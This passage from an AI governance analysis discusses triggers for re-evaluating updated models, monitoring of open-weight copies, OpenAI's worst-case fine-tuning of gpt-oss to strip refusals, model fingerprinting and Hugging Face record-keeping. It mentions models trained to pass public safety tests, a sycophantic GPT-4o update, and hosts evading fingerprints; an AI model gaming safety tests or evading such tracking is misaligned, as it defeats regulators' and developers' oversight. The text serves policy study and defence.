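Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

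A capability trigger applies when a change moves a model's score on a set of benchmarks past a fixed threshold, significantly alters what it refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The developer must then repeat the full evaluation. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold, even if no particular ability has changed. The developer then updates its documentation. A component trigger applies when the developer changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, a tool or the routing between models. The developer must log and disclose that change within a fixed period.

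The advantage of this approach is that different changes require different amounts of work. A developer that rewrites its system prompt would only have to disclose the change. But if the new prompt made the model answer questions about nerve agents, the capability trigger would require a full evaluation as well.

Any numerical thresholds in the proposal are only illustrative, and choosing real ones would be hard. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so scores vary even when nothing has changed. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Most harmless updates would then lead to a full evaluation. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more small, real changes.

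A large change in a score may also exaggerate the change in a model's ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. This was partly because the later version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked to, so it may not have lost much ability. If a drop like this sets off a drift trigger, it justifies a note in the file but probably not a full safety evaluation.

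Developers could also tailor their models to the tests. If the 1,000 prompts in the safety set are public, a company can train its model to refuse those and neglect the rest. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. They designed the triggers for hosted models and left modified copies of open-weight models to future work.

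The proposal's capability trigger would have missed the GPT-4o update unless the safety tests happened to include sycophancy. The drift trigger would probably have caught it, because OpenAI's own testers had noticed a change in tone, but it would have led only to a better entry in the documentation, not to a new safety evaluation. That entry might have helped outsiders find the cause sooner, but it would not have stopped the release.

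### Where the rules disagree

In the cases below, the original model has systemic risk and took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and its developer has signed the Code. The last column assumes that a regulator has adopted the behavioural triggers for hosted models and chosen reasonable thresholds.

| Change | One-third threshold | Measure 7.6 | Behavioural triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's fine-tune of 10^21 operations weakens refusals | Customer does not become a provider | Developer reassesses if it learns of the change and considers it material | Full evaluation |
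| The developer's own fine-tune of 10^21 operations weakens refusals | Not applicable; the developer updates its file | Full assessment before release, if material | Full evaluation |
| The developer adds a web browser and a code interpreter, with no training | Not applicable; the developer updates its file | Full assessment before release, if material | Disclosure; full evaluation if a dangerous ability appears |
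| A customer trains the model on medical texts with 1.2 × 10^25 operations; its risks stay the same | Customer becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties | Developer probably does nothing | Documentation update |
| Nobody changes the model, but researchers publish a much better test | Nothing | Reassessment, if the new test casts serious doubt on the old results | Nothing |

The first case is the most worrying because a small firm has weakened the safeguards of a very capable model, and the EU's current rules may not require a file or a new assessment for the fine-tuned version. The original model's developer might discover the problem if it hosts that version, but only by checking for it.

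The medical case has the opposite problem. If the tests found no change in risk, it would seem strange to regulate this firm more heavily than the one that weakened the refusals. However, a firm that uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations can afford some paperwork, and the Commission is right that the original developer can't easily foresee such a large change.

Behavioural triggers do worst in the last case because they compare the model only with its own earlier behaviour. If a model was always dangerous but the old tests missed the danger, it will show no drift. This is a good reason to keep Measure 7.6 even if regulators adopt the triggers.

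Any of these rules would need to handle emergency repairs carefully. OpenAI was right to rewrite GPT-4o's system prompt on Sunday night without a full assessment, even though this changed the model's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people. Measure 7.6 allows for this, since a repair that lowers the risk gives no reason to doubt the justification. Rules based on behavioural triggers would need an explicit exception for returning to a version the developer has already assessed.

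### Evidence that would settle it

Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules on a record of real updates. A study could start with a developer's complete list of past changes and the snapshots from before and after each one. An outside team would fully reassess a sample of the changes without knowing which ones each rule would have flagged. The team could then count the serious changes each rule caught or missed and the harmless ones it flagged.

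In an invented example of the results, 10 of 200 updates turn out to have made the old assessment seriously wrong. The developer, using its judgment under Measure 7.6, flagged 12 updates, including 6 of the 10. A set of behavioural tests flagged 80, including 9 of the 10. Using the tests would catch three more serious changes but require 68 more assessments, or about 23 for each extra change caught. Those assessments would be well worth doing if the changes concerned biological weapons, but not if they concerned rude jokes.

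The sample has to include updates that no rule flagged, since otherwise nobody would find the ones the rules missed. If evaluators reassess 60 randomly chosen unflagged updates and find no problems, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of unflagged updates have one. This is a lot of work for a fairly modest conclusion, but a developer could spread it over a year or two.

Such a study needs old weights, system prompts and filters, which the Code's ten-year file does not include. It also needs a developer willing to let outsiders count its mistakes. The assessors already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be well placed to run the study, if their agreements allow it.

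Researchers could test the one-third threshold sooner, and without anyone's permission, by taking a random sample of published fine-tunes of one open-weight model, estimating the compute used for each, and running the same safety tests on all of them. The Commission's approach would look much better if refusals had changed most in the fine-tunes that used the most compute, but the two fine-tuning studies suggest this is unlikely.

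## Who can watch copies held by others

How much anyone can monitor a copy of a model depends mainly on how it left the developer's servers. Researchers can study fine-tunes of an open-weight model that people have published. Other copies never appear in public, and the developer may not know they exist.

### Four kinds of copy

The developer has the most control over a copy that a host runs under contract. The contract can require the host to send usage figures, report abuse, install new versions, and delete the weights when the agreement ends. The EU's Code of Practice leaves this to negotiation. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter, signatories acknowledge that cooperation with licensees is important, but no measure requires them to obtain a host's logs. A developer that didn't negotiate access to those logs may have to investigate a serious incident without them.

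The developer of an open-weight model can count downloads and read what users post online, but it can't see how people use the copies they download. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them without any relationship with OpenAI, on classified networks that have no outside connection. A criminal gang can also run them offline without dealing with OpenAI.

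A derivative is a model made by modifying another one, for instance by fine-tuning it, merging it with a second model or compressing it. Anyone can find a derivative if its maker uploads it and names the original model, but the original developer may never learn about it if the maker keeps it private or hides its origin. A derivative may also have weaker safeguards, even if its maker didn't intend that.

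Stolen copies are the hardest to follow. Under the Code, signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. These precautions may reveal a theft, but not what the thief does with the weights. The developer must report the theft within five days of learning of it. But an incident can count as resolved before anyone has recovered the weights, so the developer could file its final report while the stolen copy is still running.

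| Copy | What the developer can see | What it can correct | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host under contract | Whatever the contract provides, from monthly totals to full logs | Weights and filters, if the host must install updates | The licence, and the weights if the host really deletes them |
| Public download | Download counts and public posts | Only future downloads; nobody has to install an update | Its own download link |
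| Modified derivative | Public derivatives with a known parent | Nothing directly; it can warn the maker | Nothing directly; it can ask a model library to remove a public copy |
| Stolen or leaked copy | Usually nothing, unless somebody offers it openly | Nothing | Nothing directly; a court might order a known holder to delete it |

### Monitoring after retirement

Under the Code's glossary, post-market monitoring lasts "until the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". Suppose a signatory publishes a model's weights in March 2027 and takes down the download page in March 2029, by which time 300 companies have built products on the model. The signatory's monitoring commitment appears to end when the page comes down, although the companies and their customers go on using the model as before.

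The glossary doesn't specify whose offer counts, so the AI Office could argue that a model is still available while any host sells it. Some hosts retire models later than the developer does. If only the developer's own offer counts, a developer can end its monitoring duty by deleting a web page, which creates a bad incentive, especially when a model has begun to cause problems.

The commitment to track and report serious incidents may last longer. It applies "along the entire model lifecycle", and the glossary doesn't define when a lifecycle ends. If the lifecycle continues after a model is retired, the developer still has to look for serious incidents involving that model. This would be a sensible minimum, and the AI Office should confirm that it applies.

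Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to secure a model until its weights are available for public download or securely deleted. If a developer retires a hosted model in 2029 and archives the weights until deleting them in 2035, monitoring ends at retirement but security continues for six more years. For an open-weight model, the duty to secure the weights ends on the day of publication, but monitoring continues until retirement.

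It makes sense for Commitment 6 to end once anyone can download the model, because guarding the file is then pointless. Ending monitoring at retirement makes much less sense, since people may go on using the model. A better rule would require light monitoring for at least as long as the developer must keep the model's technical file. The developer would read incident reports and answer investigators' questions, which would take little work.

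Commitment 6 also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. As open-weight models improve, most retired hosted models will eventually qualify, which could end the protection of their archived weights early. A thief would usually gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at something dangerous.

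### Testing for the worst before release

Some people think developers must rely mainly on assessment before release, because that is the last time they control every copy. A developer can repair a hosted model overnight, but it can't repair or recall copies that others have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly interprets the Code as encouraging safeguards, documentation and warnings before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterwards. That is a fair description of what works best, but the Code's monitoring measure does not exempt open-weight models.

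The usual tests before release are not enough, because they measure how often the published model refuses harmful requests, and someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. OpenAI assumed the attacker had expert staff and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, and could retrain the larger gpt-oss model but not build a similar one from scratch.

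The team first trained the model to comply with requests it had refused, which brought refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. They then trained it further in hacking and in biology, where it could use a web browser. They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", its threshold for severe risk. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

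In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than an open-weight model from DeepSeek. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The model's hacking ability improved very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals made no difference, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. No model, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level security puzzles. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably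 attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released both models.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, and few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods. But OpenAI judged the results while wanting to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were fairly simple, and more training on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped an attacker.

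A bigger problem is that the test measured what an attacker could do in August 2025. The weights haven't changed since, but attackers can now run them with better agent software and use newer models to prepare training data. The result is a poor guide to the worst case in 2030.

Outsiders can repeat the test without OpenAI's permission because they have the weights. If they found that an old model had become dangerous, nobody could recall it, but companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers, and developers could be more careful with the next release.

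Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with another OpenAI model and found no substantial effect from the halving. More recent work on filtering is more encouraging, though removing hazardous documents differs from halving the data on a whole subject. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information from a search tool.

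### Watching through the wider ecosystem

Others hope that model libraries, hosts, researchers and developers can together see much of what a single developer can't. The most detailed plan is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI. It covers only open-weight models near the frontier of capability.

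Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that developers can no longer observe a model once people download it, and propose three indirect signals. Developers can study abuse of similar hosted models to guess how people misuse the downloaded ones. They can monitor derivatives on public sites. They can also share early warnings and help one another respond to incidents. Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that these methods "do not close the visibility gap".

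Abuse of hosted models is a biased guide to abuse of downloaded copies, because criminals who fear the developer's logs have a good reason to use a copy the developer can't monitor. A developer might see plenty of clumsy phishing on its own service but few of the most careful attacks. This evidence still helps developers learn which new kinds of misuse exist.

Monitoring public derivatives could help limit misuse by unskilled users. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-funded groups with resources similar to a developer's. Ordinary users can't easily remove a large model's safeguards, but they can download a version without them. A library that finds and removes the most popular of these versions could therefore hinder many unskilled users at once. It would do almost nothing about a well-funded group that makes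 its own version and keeps it private.

The framework also sorts models into zones before release:

| Zone | Release | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable, including likely modified versions | Full publication of the weights | Basic documentation and monitoring through feedback channels |
| Yellow: tolerable with extra measures | Staged or restricted, for example to vetted researchers or through an API | Developers and hosting platforms apply safeguards while evaluation continues |
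| Red: unacceptable | Suspended or postponed | Reassessment; if the weights are already public, the wider ecosystem has to respond |

Z.AI used a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and the developer some evidence of real use while it can still decide against publishing the weights. For a dangerous model, this is probably the most useful part of the plan.

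The yellow zone protects the public only while the weights stay private or every approved user keeps them safe. The framework also recommends judging the factors together instead of testing each one separately, which leaves the developer a lot of freedom to choose green. If a published model turns red, "ecosystem-level responses" may amount to removing public copies and warning possible victims, so somebody should decide in advance who sends the warnings.

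### Monitoring only added risk

A third group would spend most of the monitoring effort on models that make something newly possible. If criminals can already get the same help from ten free models, watching an eleventh won't protect anyone. Millions of models are online, and few people understand dangerous capabilities. The framework partly follows this reasoning. A release that exceeds the best closed models gets the most testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one far below them needs only a simple evaluation and self-governance. The exemption in Commitment 6 rests on much the same idea.

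Wallace and colleagues estimated how much risk gpt-oss added by testing it against open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these already scored about as well as the released model. The team compared a retrained version of gpt-oss with competitors it hadn't retrained, so it probably erred on the side of caution and overestimated the added risk.

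Small increases in risk add up. If each new open-weight model were 5% better at some dangerous task than the best one before it, no single release would look alarming, but the tenth would be 63% better than the best model before the first release. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute as well as added risk. Testers could do so by comparing each release with both the latest rival and a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of January 2025.

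Added risk is also a poor guide to accidents. A model that gives wrong advice about drug doses adds no new capability, but if 5,000 clinics use it, somebody needs to find the fault and tell the clinics. It makes sense to monitor the most capable models most closely for misuse, but the number of users matters more for accidents.

### What happens to records on Hugging Face

The best evidence on what outsiders can track comes from Hugging Face, the largest public model library. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models there and arranged them into family trees. One model from IBM, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives in a tree of five generations.

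About 67% of the models had a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording marked them as automatically generated. A short card can be adequate, since it can refer readers to the parent's card, but readers can't learn from a software template whether the derivative is still safe.

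Popular models have more documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

| What they found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Fields specifically about safety | 376 | 75.2% |
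| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75% includes many models whose safety sections warn only that the model may produce harmful content, without describing any test or result. Among the 500, more popular models did not have better documentation, so user demand doesn't seem to be improving it.

Developers often publish a model under a standard open-source licence that allows any use, then list forbidden uses in a separate use policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often override the policy. Even where the policy is binding, the developer usually cannot find out who is breaking it.

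Licence restrictions also disappear as people modify models. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models whose licences restricted harmful uses. The share that still showed such restrictions halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is one modification such as a fine-tune or a merge. At that rate, about 59% would still show them after one step and 20% after three.

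The paper also reports how often the public record was complete enough to work out which terms applied. This share fell to 38% after one step, was sometimes above half over the next three, and was 9% after seven. The paper calls seven steps the "governance horizon" because at least 80% of models beyond it lack sufficient evidence.

Recording the first derivation from a model probably matters more than tracing long chains of derivatives. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models two or more derivation steps from the original. If a library could fix only one thing, it should make sure that each direct derivative of a well-known model has a complete record.

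Xu and colleagues measured the loss of licence text, but nobody seems to have measured the loss of safety findings in the same way. Safety findings are probably passed on less often, because copying a licence takes a few seconds and rerunning a safety test can take days. Copying the parent model's safety scores would be worse than leaving them out, because fine-tuning may have made them false. Developers who publish a derivative should instead link to the parent's results in the model card and state whether anybody has repeated the tests on the derivative.

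Even the family trees of models are incomplete. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model but doesn't require it or check the answer, and over 60% of models there have no recorded parent. Some of those models are originals, so the figure overstates how many records are missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that 52.7% of the models it studied had a recorded parent but no record of how they were derived from it. Hugging Face leaves such models out of its family trees.

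### Tracing copies by fingerprint

When the paperwork is missing, investigators can look for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's weights or answers that tends to survive modification. A secure hash can't identify a modified copy because any change to the model changes the hash.

One method of identifying a derivative requires only the ability to send text to the model and see its output. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the same random pieces of text to a suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated models, and record the next word or part of a word that each predicts. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 pieces and with the unrelated model it matches most often on 410. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the suspect is probably derived from the possible parent.

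In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80–90% of the true derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. If there were 1,000 derivatives, a tester who found 85% of them and was right about 90% of the models flagged would find 850, miss 150 and wrongly flag about 94 other models. This is accurate enough for deciding which models to investigate, but not for removing a model or suing its maker. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on frontier models.

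If the weights are public, investigators can compare them directly. The modelDNA tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes, so scanning a large library is practical. It gives a probability with each answer and gives no answer when the evidence is weak. This is sensible because a small company could lose its customers over a false accusation.

How well a fingerprint survives depends on the method and the modification. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several methods and found that heavy fine-tuning weakened some weight-based ones. Its own method gave a similarity close to 1 for every fine-tuned model and stayed stable after pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters. Other researchers should repeat that result before anyone relies on it.

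*EverTracer* (2025) shows how much the choice of measure matters. After some kinds of pruning, its fingerprint succeeded less than 30% of the time, but its AUC score stayed above 0.74, which the paper describes as strong and reliable. An AUC of 0.74 means that the test ranks a true case above a false one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a useful hint but seems too weak to justify action against anyone.

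All of these figures are for people who aren't trying hard to hide. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a determined host could completely evade ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping its model useful. Fingerprints are therefore best for filling gaps in carelessly kept records and catching lazy copying. They are least reliable against thieves and serious criminals, and they can't find a private copy that investigators can't query or inspect.

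### What libraries and hosts could record

Much of the missing information would be easy to collect when somebody uploads a model. A library could keep a permanent entry for each version, with:

- a hash of every file, and the parent's hash if there is one
- how the maker modified the parent
- any restrictions on use that came with the parent
- which safety tests somebody has repeated on this version, including "none"
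- a contact address for warnings about faults

The library could check the claimed parent with a fingerprint and mark doubtful cases as unconfirmed. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with similar information that would also disclose whether other models supplied training data or feedback. Comparing weights might not reveal this connection, because a model can learn another model's faults from its answers without sharing any of its weights.

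Rules about uploads would have to cover models with no known history. Xu and colleagues simulated several such rules. One made derivatives inherit their parents' restrictions. It did not extend the seven-step horizon when the library applied it to fewer than half of the models with missing licences, partly because many of them had no ancestor with a known licence. Requiring every model to declare its terms worked better. At 75% enforcement, the average horizon rose to about 20 steps, though individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30. But the simulated rule treated models of unknown origin as restricted by default, so some of them would get a definite but incorrect label.

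Hosts could record the hash of the weights they run, the filters they use, the dates they start and stop offering a model, its monthly traffic, and the number of confirmed cases of abuse. None of this requires them to publish anyone's conversations. A host under contract could send these records to the developer. A host that downloaded an open-weight model usually has no contract with its developer, so a regulator would have to require the records or persuade large hosts to share them.

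These records would be especially useful for small open-source models, whose developers often have no duty under the AI Act to keep a technical file. They would also help a developer warn people about serious faults. If a researcher found one in a base model, the library could notify the maker of every recorded derivative the same day. Each maker would still have to decide whether to install a fix.

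### Tests of whether tracking works

A good first test of a tracking system would be for an independent team to make 100 modified versions of a well-known model, give some of them false histories, and upload them without telling the people who run the system. If the system found 85, its true success rate for models like these would probably be between about 77% and 91%. The team should also upload models unrelated to the original, to count how many the system wrongly identifies as derivatives, and report separate results for the versions it had tried to disguise.

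A developer could also test whether warnings reach people by announcing a real but minor repair to an open-weight model and counting how many hosts and makers of derivatives install it within 30 days. The count should give more weight to versions with many users, because most users may still be protected if the makers of the 20 most popular derivatives install the repair and the makers of 900 obscure ones don't.

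Neither test shows whether tracking helps with serious misuse. To find out, investigators would need to review confirmed cases in which criminals used an open-weight model and record how often they could identify the exact version, find where the criminals got it, and get other public copies removed. They should include cases in which they identified nothing, because counting only successful investigations would make tracking look more effective than it is.
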